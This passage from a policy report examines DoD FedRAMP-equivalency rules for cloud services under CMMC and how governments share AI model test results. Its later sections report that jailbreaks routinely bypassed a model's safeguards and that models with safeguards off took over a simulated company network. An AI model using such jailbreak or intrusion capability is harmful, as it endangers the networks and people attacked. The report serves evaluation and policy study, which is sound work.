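A better reason is that agencies can check whether the provider of an authorized service makes the repairs it promised. The provider sends monthly reports to its agency customers, who can object if it misses a repair date. McKeown said the department's problem was that it lacked the capacity to accept or track remediation plans as FedRAMP does. Without such tracking, a provider could promise the same repair year after year, and only its customers and the assessor it pays would know. Requiring full compliance spares the department that supervision. It also gives a small contractor an easy way to check a service, by seeing whether the 3PAO's report has any open findings.

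Audits of federal cloud use found several officials who could not show that they had read the monthly reports, so supervision of authorized services is weaker than the rules suggest.

The department has also chosen to accept risk on contractors' systems. The clause lets a contractor that cannot meet a NIST 800-171 requirement propose an alternative, and the department's chief information officer decides whether it is equally effective. In 2020, the department said such decisions typically took five business days. It also declined then to set a passing score for contractors' own systems under the clause, calling this "essentially a risk decision" for the military office that needed the work. The clause offers no similar way to vary the Moderate baseline for a cloud service. The memo could have given someone at the department the power to accept three minor gaps in a design program, but it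 did not.

### GCC High, before and after December 26, 2024

Microsoft's Office 365 GCC High, a version of its office software that many defense contractors use for sensitive data, was on both sides of this line in one year. According to Summit 7, Microsoft created its government versions because of FedRAMP's requirements, and contractors need them because ordinary commercial clouds do not take on the clause's incident duties. When Summit 7 wrote about the memo, GCC High was still going through a new FedRAMP authorization.

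In May 2024, a Microsoft employee posting as carleysalmon warned contractors that assessors would ask for the body of evidence of any cloud provider without an authorization on the FedRAMP Marketplace (*Got a FedRAMP Equivalency Body of Evidence?*, 2024). According to the post, contractors had to apply for the GCC High evidence, and Microsoft gave access to those it approved. An April 2025 update added that FedRAMP had authorized GCC High on December 26, 2024.

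Before GCC High was authorized, a contractor that kept CUI there had to obtain and validate Microsoft's evidence. Afterward, it could point to the Marketplace listing. The authorization relieved contractors of a duty that few could perform well. It also allowed Microsoft to have open assessment findings, which would have disqualified GCC High under the memo the week before. The authorization did not itself change the software or make any contractor's files safer.

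The case also shows that the two categories are easy to confuse. Summit 7 advised contractors with equivalent providers to consider moving to an authorized service such as GCC High, but noted later on the same page that GCC High was awaiting re-authorization. A contractor that took the advice immediately would have replaced one equivalent service with another. The move might still have been a good one, since Microsoft had evidence ready and most small software companies did not, but the contractor would have had to check that evidence.

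### Equivalency in the CMMC rule

For years, contractors mostly assessed their own compliance with NIST 800-171. The Department of Defense's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program is meant to verify that compliance. The department's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program*, published on October 15, 2024, set out the program in Part 170 of Title 32 of the federal regulations. Once the program is in force, certain contractors must reach a particular CMMC level before they can win a contract.

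Level 2 covers the 110 requirements of NIST 800-171. Depending on the contract, either the contractor or an independent firm called a C3PAO does the assessment. A C3PAO assesses the contractor, unlike a 3PAO, which assesses the cloud service. The two terms are easily confused, and even Ignyte's article on the memo uses the wrong one. Level 3 adds 24 requirements for the most valuable information, and DIBCAC does those assessments. The Department of Defense estimates in its slides that about 1,500 companies will need Level 3.

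The rule made cloud services part of these assessments. A cloud provider that handles a contractor's CUI must meet the "FedRAMP (Moderate or equivalent)" requirements of the DFARS clause. A contractor that cannot show that its provider meets them may now fail to get the CMMC status it needs to win work. When only the clause applied, the contractor risked DIBCAC finding the problem after the award.

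The rule, eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), accepts either an authorized service or one that meets equivalent requirements, and leaves the meaning of equivalency to department policy, which is the memo. Keeping the memo's definition out of the regulation avoided a conflict that Schneider had worried about. The department had published its draft of the rule within days of the memo, and the memo appeared to be stricter, so adding its terms to the final rule could have been a bigger change than the public had been given a chance to comment on. Leaving the definition to policy also lets the department tighten or relax equivalency with another memo.

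The rule is clearer about which outside companies need FedRAMP. It distinguishes CUI from security protection data, which is information that a contractor's defenses produce or depend on, such as activity logs and firewall settings. The table combines the department's slides with accounts of the final rule in Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Publishes Final CMMC Program Rule* (2024) and the National Law Review.

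| What the outside company handles | If it is a cloud provider | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| CUI, with or without security protection data | Needs FedRAMP Moderate or equivalency | The contractor's assessor examines its services |
| Security protection data only | The contractor's assessor examines its services | The contractor's assessor examines its services |
| Neither | Outside the rule's definition of a service provider | Outside the rule's definition of a service provider |

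The machine shop could therefore send its activity logs to a cloud company that watches for intruders, and that company would not need FedRAMP authorization or equivalency. If the shop also used the company to back up its drawings, the company would have to meet all 323 controls. This distinction is sensible, although stolen firewall settings could also help an intruder reach the drawings.

The department refused to accept ISO/IEC 27001 certification in place of the Moderate baseline. According to Greenberg Traurig, the department considered the NIST requirements the appropriate standard. A cloud company that had already paid for an ISO audit would still have to pay a 3PAO.

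The rule gives contractors more leeway than their cloud providers. A contractor can receive a conditional Level 2 status with a score of 88 out of 110 if it meets all the requirements the department considers essential. It then has 180 days to meet the rest. An equivalent cloud service holding the same drawings must have no open findings from its assessment. The department evidently can track short-term remediation plans when it builds a system to do so, which weakens McKeown's argument about capacity, at least for services that need only a few months to close their gaps.

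It also did little to prevent repeated work among contractors, the kind of duplication FedRAMP was supposed to end among agencies. If 50 contractors use the same equivalent design program, each must obtain and validate the same evidence, and each contractor's assessor may have to review it again. The department makes no finding of equivalency that other contractors could cite, so one assessor might accept the evidence and another reject it.

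CMMC requirements could be put into contracts only through a separate change to the DFARS, which was still a proposal at the time of the October 2024 rule. The department planned to introduce the requirements in four phases over three years. In July 2026, the DoW CIO's library still listed the equivalency memo, along with a newer memo suspending the second phase.

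## The dispute over equivalency since the memo, 2024 to 2026

The best-documented objections to the equivalency memo are more about how a cloud provider has to prove its security than how much security it needs. The most detailed come from PreVeil, which sells encrypted email and file storage to more than 3,000 small and medium defense contractors. When the Defense Department asked industry in 2026 how to reform CMMC, PreVeil urged it to keep the equivalency requirement but rewrite the memo. The company has already proved equivalency, so easier rules would cut its costs but also let in competitors.

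### A stricter standard than FedRAMP's

The memo does not allow open findings from an assessment, although FedRAMP does. PreVeil considers this backward because the rule holds commercial services to a stricter standard than the one agencies themselves rely on. PreVeil needed three years to prove equivalency. It had to comply with all of the roughly 325 controls, pay for a 3PAO assessment every year and go through a DIBCAC examination that lasted several weeks.

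The argument for the department's strictness is that, before the memo, a contractor could accept a cloud provider's claim of equivalency without any independent test. Contractors' assessments of their own systems suggest how unreliable such claims can be. PreVeil, which does not defend the memo's details, reports that DIBCAC routinely finds contractors' security to be far below the scores they gave themselves. Cloud providers may be more careful, but there is no obvious reason to accept their claims without testing them.

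A contractor also cannot accept risk on the government's behalf. If a foreign intelligence service steals the Navy's drawings, the Navy suffers most of the harm, while a machine shop choosing a design program may care mainly that it is cheap and familiar. The government lets only federal officials accept such risks for its own systems, and the same reasoning applies here.

Both arguments justify an independent test and stopping the shop from waiving a gap, but neither justifies stopping a federal official from waiving one. The only remaining argument for that restriction is McKeown's weak one about the department's capacity to track repairs.

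### Evidence that customers cannot judge and providers do not want to share

The memo also requires each contractor to validate the body of evidence, a file that security specialists write for other specialists. The few checks a small shop can make add little assurance, and one office could make them for all contractors. The department can fairly reply that the shop chose the program and has been responsible for its provider's compliance since 2016.

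Providers worry about exposing their security documents. PreVeil has to give every defense customer its security plan, assessment reports and scan results, so more than 3,000 companies hold what it calls "the blueprint of our defenses". A hostile government could set up a small contractor and become a customer to get these documents. FedRAMP packages also circulate, but among federal staff who have signed nondisclosure agreements.

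The memo's requirement to share evidence with contractors is defensible for the security plan, because a contractor can hardly ensure the security of a service it knows nothing about, and a well-designed service should stay safe even if outsiders know its design. These arguments are weaker for scan results and lists of unpatched servers, which an intruder could use to decide where to start. A provider can screen people who request its evidence, as Microsoft did for GCC High, but it can't refuse customers who need the documents for their own assessments.

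### Small companies on both sides

The cost of proving equivalency depends little on how many customers a provider has. A specialized design program with 40 defense customers may need the same 3PAO assessment as an email service with thousands. PreVeil says that extremely few commercial services have tried to prove equivalency. There is no official list of equivalent services to check this against, but the expense makes it plausible.

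When few providers take part, contractors have less choice. One small manufacturer complained about this in *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026), a collection of member comments from a trade association, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement. Companies like it move to FedRAMP-authorized products because these seem the safest way to pass an assessment, and then pay more for licenses, migration and training. The manufacturer thought some ordinary commercial services would protect its data well enough. PreVeil likewise complains that consultants and assessors steered small contractors toward expensive authorized suites as the "safe bet".

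Judging by its 2020 answers to contractors, the department would reply that cloud providers do not need the allowances NIST made for small contractors. Aircraft drawings are equally valuable to a thief whether the company storing them is large or small. This is a good reason to hold small providers to the same standard, but not to make them prove to each customer separately that they meet it.

### One assessment and 500 reviews

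Equivalency is a poor form of reuse. Every customer can use the 3PAO's testing, which is the expensive part, but contractors and their assessors keep reviewing the same results because they have no central decision to rely on.

PreVeil says that DIBCAC has reviewed its platform and that dozens of C3PAOs, the firms that assess contractors, have examined it in more than 100 customer assessments. According to PreVeil, each new assessor still reviews the same platform and bills by the hour, because the rules don't let assessors rely on earlier work. PreVeil presents FedRAMP as the solution, with one assessment that every agency relies on. That overstates how much agencies rely on the assessment, since they still review packages and some have repeated the testing, but FedRAMP does at least publish a list of the services it has accepted.

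Suppose 500 contractors use the same equivalent design program and all have an outside assessment in the same year. The hours in the table are invented. Each contractor spends 12 hours getting and checking the evidence, and its assessor spends 8. Under a central system, DIBCAC would spend 300 hours on a first review and 100 on a follow-up six months later, and each contractor would spend an hour confirming the result.

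| Arrangement | Calculation | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| Every contractor and every assessor reviews the evidence | 500 × (12 + 8) | 10,000 |
| DIBCAC reviews it, and contractors look up the decision | 300 + 100 + 500 × 1 | 900 |
| The same, but one assessor in five reviews the evidence anyway | 900 + 100 × 8 | 1,700 |
| No central decision, and everyone spends only an hour on the evidence | 500 × (1 + 1) | 1,000 |

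On these assumptions, a central decision saves 9,100 hours, or 91%. It takes less total time than separate reviews once 22 contractors use the service. For a service with only five defense customers, separate reviews would take 100 hours and a central decision would take 405 hours, so a central system would need a lighter process for niche services.

The last row may be closer to what happens at many small companies. If everyone only glances at the evidence, the total is not much higher than under a central system, but nobody has studied the file properly. Even if five hundred people check the date on a report, they are unlikely to notice that the 3PAO tested the wrong servers.

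Under central review, however, one mistake by DIBCAC would affect all 500 contractors. Separate reviews protect against this less than their number suggests, because the reviewers all read the same 3PAO report and generally do not retest the service.

### MITRE's interviews

Complaints about repeated reviews also come from sources with no product to sell. Between July and November 2025, researchers at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, used interviews, questionnaires and focus groups to gather views on the department's security rules. MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2025) mainly concerns contractors that do classified work, but its cybersecurity chapter also covers cloud services and CMMC.

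MITRE describes its findings as based on the experiences of 6,734 companies, but it questioned 105 organizations: 65 defense contractors, 5 companies new to defense work, 21 security service providers, and 14 councils and consortia. The larger figure also includes 3,269 companies that the service providers represented and 3,360 that the councils and consortia represented. A council may know its members' common complaints well, but its answer does not amount to a separate answer from each member.

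The organizations told MITRE that reviewers kept reexamining identical cloud setups when nothing significant had changed. There was often no standard for what evidence to provide, so some companies submitted formal plans and others submitted screenshots. Some reviewers rejected evidence that others had accepted. Government assessors said that even a FedRAMP authorization could count as authoritative or insufficient, depending on the military service, the authorizing official or the team. In the questionnaire, 47% of respondents reported that the required documents differed between authorization paths.

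Contractors also said that reviewers blamed them for controls that their cloud providers managed. One complained, "We are asked for proof of things we cannot see and do not control." This problem is built into equivalency, which requires a contractor such as a machine shop to vouch for patching on servers it doesn't run.

Some assessors were unsure whether a company needed FedRAMP or equivalency at all. MITRE calls one such problem "cloud-within-cloud", where a company runs its service on a larger provider's cloud. For example, a local firm might manage a machine shop's backups on storage it rents from a large cloud company. One assessor might treat the firm as a managed service and examine its work as part of the shop's own assessment. Another might treat it as a cloud provider, so the firm would have to meet all 323 Moderate controls and hire a 3PAO. The backups would be equally safe either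 way, but the second reading could force the local firm to stop serving defense contractors.

One small company passed a CMMC Level 2 assessment in January and then had to support a full DIBCAC review of the same GCC High environment in October. The second review took twice as long, although the company had changed nothing. FedRAMP had authorized GCC High the previous December, so equivalency was not in dispute. Much of the work presumably concerned the company's own settings and procedures, which no central decision about a cloud service could cover.

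To reduce such repetition, MITRE recommended that reviewers presume earlier authorizations and validated evidence to be acceptable unless the risk had materially changed. Anyone who departed from that presumption would have to justify it in writing, and a central office would settle disputes. The proposal resembles the presumption of adequacy that agencies have had to apply to FedRAMP packages since 2022. It would help FedRAMP-equivalent services only if someone in the department first validated their evidence.

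The interviews are good evidence that inconsistent reviews happen, but they don't show how common they are. The organizations being assessed had an incentive to complain, but at least one government authorizing official described the same problem, telling MITRE that every reviewer treats the same cloud environment as a different system.

### Proposals for a central decision

PreVeil proposed two changes to the memo. DIBCAC would review the 3PAO's attestation and the provider's monitoring reports every six months and certify the services that conform. Contractors could then rely on the certification without handling the body of evidence. This would end most of the repeated reviews and avoid sending the provider's scan results to thousands of recipients.

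DIBCAC would also be able to accept gaps in non-critical controls if it documented its reasons, but providers would still have to implement every critical control in full. For the design program that had 320 of 323 controls in place, DIBCAC might accept that some staff were late with their security training and that the provider had not tested its recovery plan this year. It could still require the provider to keep its activity logs for longer, since the program holds aircraft drawings.

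The proposal answers the department's point about risk better than the memo does, since a federal office would make the decision with defense data in mind. But DIBCAC usually assesses security, and accepting risk is a separate responsibility. The department could give the final decision to its chief information officer, who already rules on contractors' alternatives to the 110 requirements. It would also need to decide which Moderate controls are critical, and providers would no doubt argue for a short list.

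Capacity is the most serious problem. If the invented hours above were accurate, 50 equivalent services would take 20,000 hours of DIBCAC's time in their first year, roughly the work of ten full-time staff. A shortage of reviewers had already made FedRAMP's Joint Authorization Board a bottleneck. If DIBCAC's certification became compulsory, a provider with a clean 3PAO report could wait years before selling to anyone. The department could avoid this by letting contractors keep using the existing process while a service awaits certification.

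PreVeil also wants the department to recognize end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient can read a file. The federal rules on arms exports already accept such encryption as a way to protect technical data. An intruder on the provider's servers would get only scrambled data, which is an advantage for email and file storage. The encryption would do less for a cloud-based design program that has to read a drawing to edit it. PreVeil limits its proposal to communication and file sharing, and acknowledges that this is the market it serves.

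*The DoD Said This Was Out of Scope* (2026), by Summit 7, another company in this market, makes a similar argument about managed service providers, the firms that run a contractor's computers. It argues that certifying these firms once and letting clients inherit the result was the efficient approach, and that dropping it from the CMMC rule pushed redundant work onto every client. The Cyber AB, which accredits CMMC's assessors and defends the program, told the department that it too supports cutting duplicate documents and inconsistent interpretations. The harder question is who should make the single decision and be accountable for it.

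### What the suspension of CMMC changed

On July 13, 2026, the department suspended the second phase of CMMC, which would have begun on November 10 and required many contractors to pass an outside assessment. According to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said CMMC was creating "prohibitive compliance costs", especially for small businesses. In September, the department put the suspension into a class deviation, an order that changes its purchasing rules for a whole group of contracts.

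The cloud requirement did not change, because it comes from the DFARS clause, not from CMMC. The Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures* state that the clause remains in effect, and the department's *About CMMC* page says that companies must still protect information under it. During the suspension, program offices may require only self-assessments. They must remove requirements for C3PAO or DIBCAC certification from open solicitations, and from existing contracts when they next modify those contracts. The department still carries out selected assessments of its own.

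The machine shop therefore still needs an authorized or equivalent service for its drawings, and it must still validate the evidence for an equivalent one. But an outside assessor is now less likely to check whether it did. In the 500-contractor example, the assessors' 4,000 hours would largely disappear, while the contractors' own 6,000 would remain. The suspension leaves the review to contractors, who are much less able than the assessors to understand the file. The 3PAO must still test the service, so the department has not gone back to accepting a provider's word.

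Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* that the department received over 1,100 responses on reform, totaling more than 10,000 pages. Davies said that more than half of respondents supported the pause and some degree of reform. Assessors asked how the department would now establish that contractors were following federal policy, and she admitted that it had yet to resolve this.

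A task force was to weigh the responses in a 60-day review, and Davies promised to publish its report, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps by October 27. It is unclear whether any of these steps concerns cloud equivalency, and the department is not known to have adopted either of PreVeil's proposed changes to the memo.

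The 2023 memo itself most likely still stands. The department's chief information officer listed it in July 2026, after the suspension, and PreVeil treated it as current policy when it proposed its changes. There is no sign that the department has since withdrawn or replaced it, so it makes sense for contractors to plan on the memo applying in full.

### Whether Class C counts as Moderate

The DFARS clause and the memo still refer to the Moderate baseline, but since its 2026 changes FedRAMP has certified services in Classes A to D. In a letter of August 14, 2026, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement said industry was concerned that the department would not recognize Class C as equivalent to Moderate. The Coalition asked the department to update the DFARS and align CMMC, or any successor, with FedRAMP's new rules.

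The request covers two kinds of service that deserve separate answers. A service that earned its Moderate authorization through the old Rev5 route and now carries the Class C label still relies on the same assessment. Refusing to recognize the label would not make contractors' drawings any safer, and it would send contractors looking for evidence they did not need before the label changed. The department could settle this case with a short notice recognizing the label.

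A service certified through 20x, such as Perplexity's, has met a set of security indicators, but a 3PAO may not have tested it against all 323 Moderate controls. The department could reasonably want to compare the two standards before it accepts Class C for defense data. Harper reported that Davies has said she wants to move away from "point-in-time assessments" of contractors, and 20x is based on the same idea. However, her remarks were about contractors' own systems and did not commit the department to accepting Class C.

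The question becomes urgent on June 11, 2027, when FedRAMP stops taking applications for new Rev5 certifications. If the department has not recognized 20x by then, a new cloud company could hold a Class C certification and still have to prove equivalency from scratch before a defense contractor could store drawings with it. Equivalency, which began as a fallback for services without a FedRAMP authorization, could then become the main way for new services to enter the defense market, and customers would have to review a separate body of evidence for each additional provider they use.

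As of early December 2026, the department is not known to have answered the Coalition. Until it does, a contractor considering a 20x service for CUI would be wise to get a written answer from its contracting officer or choose a service with a Rev5 certification at the old Moderate level or higher.

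## Governments sharing AI test results, 2023 to 2026

ChatGPT's FedRAMP certification covers the security of the hosted service: who can sign in, how OpenAI keeps customers' data apart, and how it handles server weaknesses. The certification doesn't cover what the underlying model can do, such as help someone break into a network, or what it tends to do, such as invent a source. Governments have tested these separately since 2023. They have compared methods and published some results together, but no known agreement requires any of them to accept another's test of a model.

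### What FedRAMP checks in an AI product

FedRAMP's own documents are consistent about this limit. The draft of FedRAMP's *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework*, a plan to let up to three kinds of new technology skip the queue, describes the aim as helping agencies protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of their data. The criteria that FedRAMP later set for giving AI services priority are similar. A service must:

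- offer business features such as single sign-on, access rights that depend on a person's role, and usage analytics;
- keep customers' data separate, and let nothing a model learns from a customer's data leave that customer's environment without permission;
- show demand from at least five large agencies, or have a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers;
- be available through the General Services Administration's main purchasing schedule;
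- be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months.

A model could satisfy all five and still give false or dangerous answers.

FedRAMP once planned to consider models' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, at least when deciding which applications to take first. It dropped that plan in June 2024, according to GSA's *Making access to AI a priority* (2024), and said it would instead look at model cards, in which developers describe a model's intended uses and limitations. This was a reasonable choice, because most agencies would have learned little about their own work from a benchmark score. But FedRAMP is not required to check the developer's description by testing the model.

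According to Will, Perplexity's certification lets the General Services Administration and the Department of Agriculture use the company's live web search with cited answers. Agriculture's staff still have to run their own tests, or find someone else's, to learn how often a cited page fails to support the answer.

### The joint tests of 2024

At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute to test advanced models. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the American one, part of NIST, is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The two governments agreed in April 2024 to work together on testing. That August, the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. A government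 can't test an unreleased model unless the developer provides access, so a country without such an agreement has to rely on a country that has one or wait for the release.

The first model that the US and UK AI Safety Institutes tested jointly before release was Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out on October 22, 2024. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the institutes ran "separate but complementary" tests of the model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and of its safeguards against misuse. In December they published a similar report on OpenAI's o1, which covered the same abilities but not the safeguards.

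In the joint evaluation, each institute ran its own tests rather than repeating the other's. To test hacking ability, the US institute used 40 public challenges. The UK institute used 47, including 32 it had kept private, and sorted them by difficulty. Both compared the new model with several older ones.

| Model | Institute and tasks | New model | Best older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US, 40 public challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
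| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | UK, "apprentice" challenges | 36% | 29% |
| o1 | US, 40 public challenges | 45% | 35% |
| o1 | UK, "apprentice" challenges | 46% | 46% |
| o1 | UK, "technical non-expert" challenges | 79% | 90% |

The two governments' tests ranked the models differently both times. In the American tests, the new Claude solved one fewer of the 40 challenges than the best older model, while the British tests put it ahead. The American tests showed a clear lead for o1, and the British tests showed none. Both sets of results may be correct, since the tasks differed, but a third government would have drawn different conclusions depending on which set it read.

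The British scores also changed between reports. In November, the best of the four models compared solved 36% of the apprentice challenges. In December, the same four models served as the reference group for o1, and the best of them solved 46%. The models had presumably not improved in a month, so the change most likely came from how the institute ran or scored the test. In the American results, the best score among those four models was 35% both times.

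Scoring can matter as much as the choice of tasks. In the tests described in the o1 report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), the US institute gave each model ten attempts at every challenge. When a challenge counted as solved if at least one attempt succeeded, o1 scored 45% and the best older model 35%. When the score was the average over single attempts, o1 scored 35% and the older model 30%. The first measure is more useful for judging the risk from attackers, who can usually tell whether a break-in has worked and try again if it hasn't. The second is better for someone who needs the model to succeed the first time.

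With only 40 tasks, neither lead is very secure. The institutes calculated the standard error, a measure of how far a score might be off by chance, by dividing the standard deviation across tasks by the square root of one less than the number of tasks. For a score of 45% on 40 tasks, that comes to about 8 percentage points. The standard error does not account for differences in the design of the test software, which the institutes said could also change the results.

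The two institutes agreed that Claude's safeguards could be bypassed. The US team found that publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, worked in most cases. The UK team also used jailbreaks of its own and could routinely get past the safeguards. Because the teams worked separately, their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

Other governments could read only part of this work. The UK did not publish its biology findings on Claude, and the o1 report includes biology results only from the US. There are good reasons to keep some of these findings secret, but a country that wants to rely on them needs a confidential way to get them. The institutes were more open about their methods. The technical report on Claude by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) includes the instructions given to the AI model that graded the US safeguard tests.

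There is no public sign that either government based a decision on the other's results. Neither country required official approval to release a model, so no one had the role of a FedRAMP authorizing official, who uses an assessment to decide whether to sign an ATO. The o1 report also warns readers not to treat its results as an indication that a model is safe or fit for release.

### How much the method changes the score

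The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, the same month as the Claude report. In a trial run, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to see how well governments could reproduce one another's results. Anyone could download the model, so none of the institutes depended on a developer for access.

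Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the scores on two public benchmarks, GSM8K and SQuAD2.0. GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions the text does not answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer.

| Institute | Math, first result | Math, final result | Reading comprehension |
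|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 |
| UK | Not listed separately | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| US | Not listed separately | 96.4% | 82.7 |

The institutes had planned to run the math test in much the same way. All three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the Americans and Singaporeans used the same examples. Their first results still differed by more than five points. After sharing code and reading the model's answers together, they traced the gap to how their software extracted the final answer and how much text it let the model write. Correcting for this lowered the model's error rate in Singapore's test from about 10% to under 4%.

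A government that had received only the 89.9% figure could not have spotted the problem, because the figure was plausible and a competent public body had produced it using a well-known benchmark. The institutes found the problem because three of them had run the same test and were willing to show each other their code.

The reading scores differed because the institutes deliberately prompted the model in different ways. The American institute asked it to reason step by step, gave it detailed instructions and spent extra time improving the prompt. The British and Singaporean institutes gave it basic instructions, with no examples in the British test and four in Singapore's. The American score was more than nine points higher than the British one, but neither needed correcting. The American score is closer to what the model can do with skilled help, and the British one may be closer to what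 an ordinary user would get.

The institutes acknowledged that these tests were easy for the model, and they chose them to study the testing process. Three expert teams still differed by several points on school arithmetic, and results could differ more on harder tests. A test that lets a model operate a computer for hours has many more settings that could affect the outcome.

### Testing in ten languages, then testing agents

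The network's next exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports the results for two downloadable models in English and nine other languages: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as privacy and violent crime. Human reviewers and an AI model both evaluated the answers.

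The effectiveness of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI judge both varied by language and kind of harm. Kenya therefore can't assume that a model that refuses a harmful request in English will also refuse it in Swahili. In the earlier pilot, Llama also did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba on a test of general knowledge. English-language results are still useful to Kenya, but they don't cover many of the people its government has to protect.

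In July 2025, the network turned to testing agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out a task in several steps. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes two sets of tests. Singapore led tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, with two models acting as agents and two others judging them. The UK led tests of hacking ability. The institutes said the scores were not their main interest, because the methods for testing agents were still too new. The work therefore gave other governments little they could rely on beyond advice on how to run their own tests.

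The US did not take part in the third exercise, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026), a study of who designs and runs such tests. The study found no published exercise after the third.

### The network in 2026

In December 2025, the group renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) and made the UK its coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. CAISI hosted the network's December meeting in San Diego. NIST (2026) promised that CAISI would keep advocating for US interests in the network and for high measurement standards.

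In July 2026, the members met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is meant for outside evaluators who run existing tests that software can grade. The guidance separates the two problems that the 2024 pilot ran into. Evaluators should always judge answers with the same scoring criteria and graders. They may vary how they get those answers from the model, for example by using different prompts, if they want to find the most it can do. They should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score.

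Following this advice would have made the pilot's reading scores much easier to interpret. But the guidance covers only a small part of what governments worry about. It leaves out tests of agents, safeguards, what models tend to do, and how much they help a person carry out a task. It also leaves out how to interpret results, which relying parties usually need the most help with.

Some members have written about these gaps separately, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it. The French institute advised evaluators to start by asking whose decision a test will inform and which results would change it. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding details that could help an attacker or let a developer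 train a model on the test questions. This advice is sensible, but it makes the most sensitive tests the hardest for another government to check. The network plans to work on guidance for agents next.

### A current case: the UK's report of December 2026

On December 1, 2026, UK AISI published the results of a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built to be hard to break into. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the target systems in every completed run. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls this a rapid advance since April, when a model first completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute had deliberately left a way into that older network, but not into Zero Energy.

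Each model started on a computer with network access but no passwords, and had to recover the scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the company's research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run.

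The table draws on the long list of conditions the institute disclosed, as reported by Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, by Constantin, and in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

| Condition | What it means for another government |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off | The test shows what the models can do without safeguards, not what a ChatGPT user can do |
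| The network had automated defenses, but no person or AI was responding to attacks | The test does not show whether defenders would have noticed and stopped the models |
| A router error let the models pose as machines inside the network | The models in effect began with a foothold, so the test does not show that they could break in from outside |
| Some Windows protections for stored passwords were off | Networks that use them may be harder to take over |
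| The systems had only updates from before September 2026 | Later updates may have closed some of the routes |
| The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users | Larger networks offer more ways in, but there is also more to search |
| The models had one narrow goal | The test does not show whether they could stay hidden or do lasting damage |
| The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days before its release | The released version may differ, and more time or better tools might produce stronger results |

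Another government could still conclude that, without safeguards, these models can cheaply find their own way through a well-defended Windows network once they have a foothold. Luck is an unlikely explanation for the success, because a model with a true success rate below about 78% in this setup would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 independent runs. The calculation applies only to Zero Energy and doesn't predict how the model would do on a different network.

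Canada's cybersecurity agency could reasonably use the British report to decide whether to warn hospitals to strengthen their internal defenses, because intruders often do get a foothold and some future attackers will have models without safeguards. The report would be little help in deciding whether Canadian government staff may use GPT-6.2 Astra, since it leaves out the safeguards, the hosted service and everything the staff would use the model for. Canada also couldn't use it to choose between OpenAI and a competitor. The institute expects to test other companies' models later but has published no comparison on this network.

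Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has already relied on the result. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the centre told all organizations that the progress of such models changes their risk. But it knew the test much better than a foreign agency would, because it had reviewed the design of Zero Energy and belongs to the same government as the institute. To repeat the test, a foreign agency would need access to the simulated network and to a version of the model with its safeguards off, which only OpenAI can provide.

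The router error is a good reason to publish the test conditions as well as the score. The institute spent five months building the network with help from a security company, but still missed the error. A government that knew only that the model had succeeded in all 12 attempts would have overestimated what it could do. In the next version, the institute plans to test the two starting points separately, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it.

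The report also supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking, the highest level in the company's safety policy. OpenAI told the press it had released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra checks on customers who want broader access. The British test was not designed to show whether those measures work.

### What European law allows

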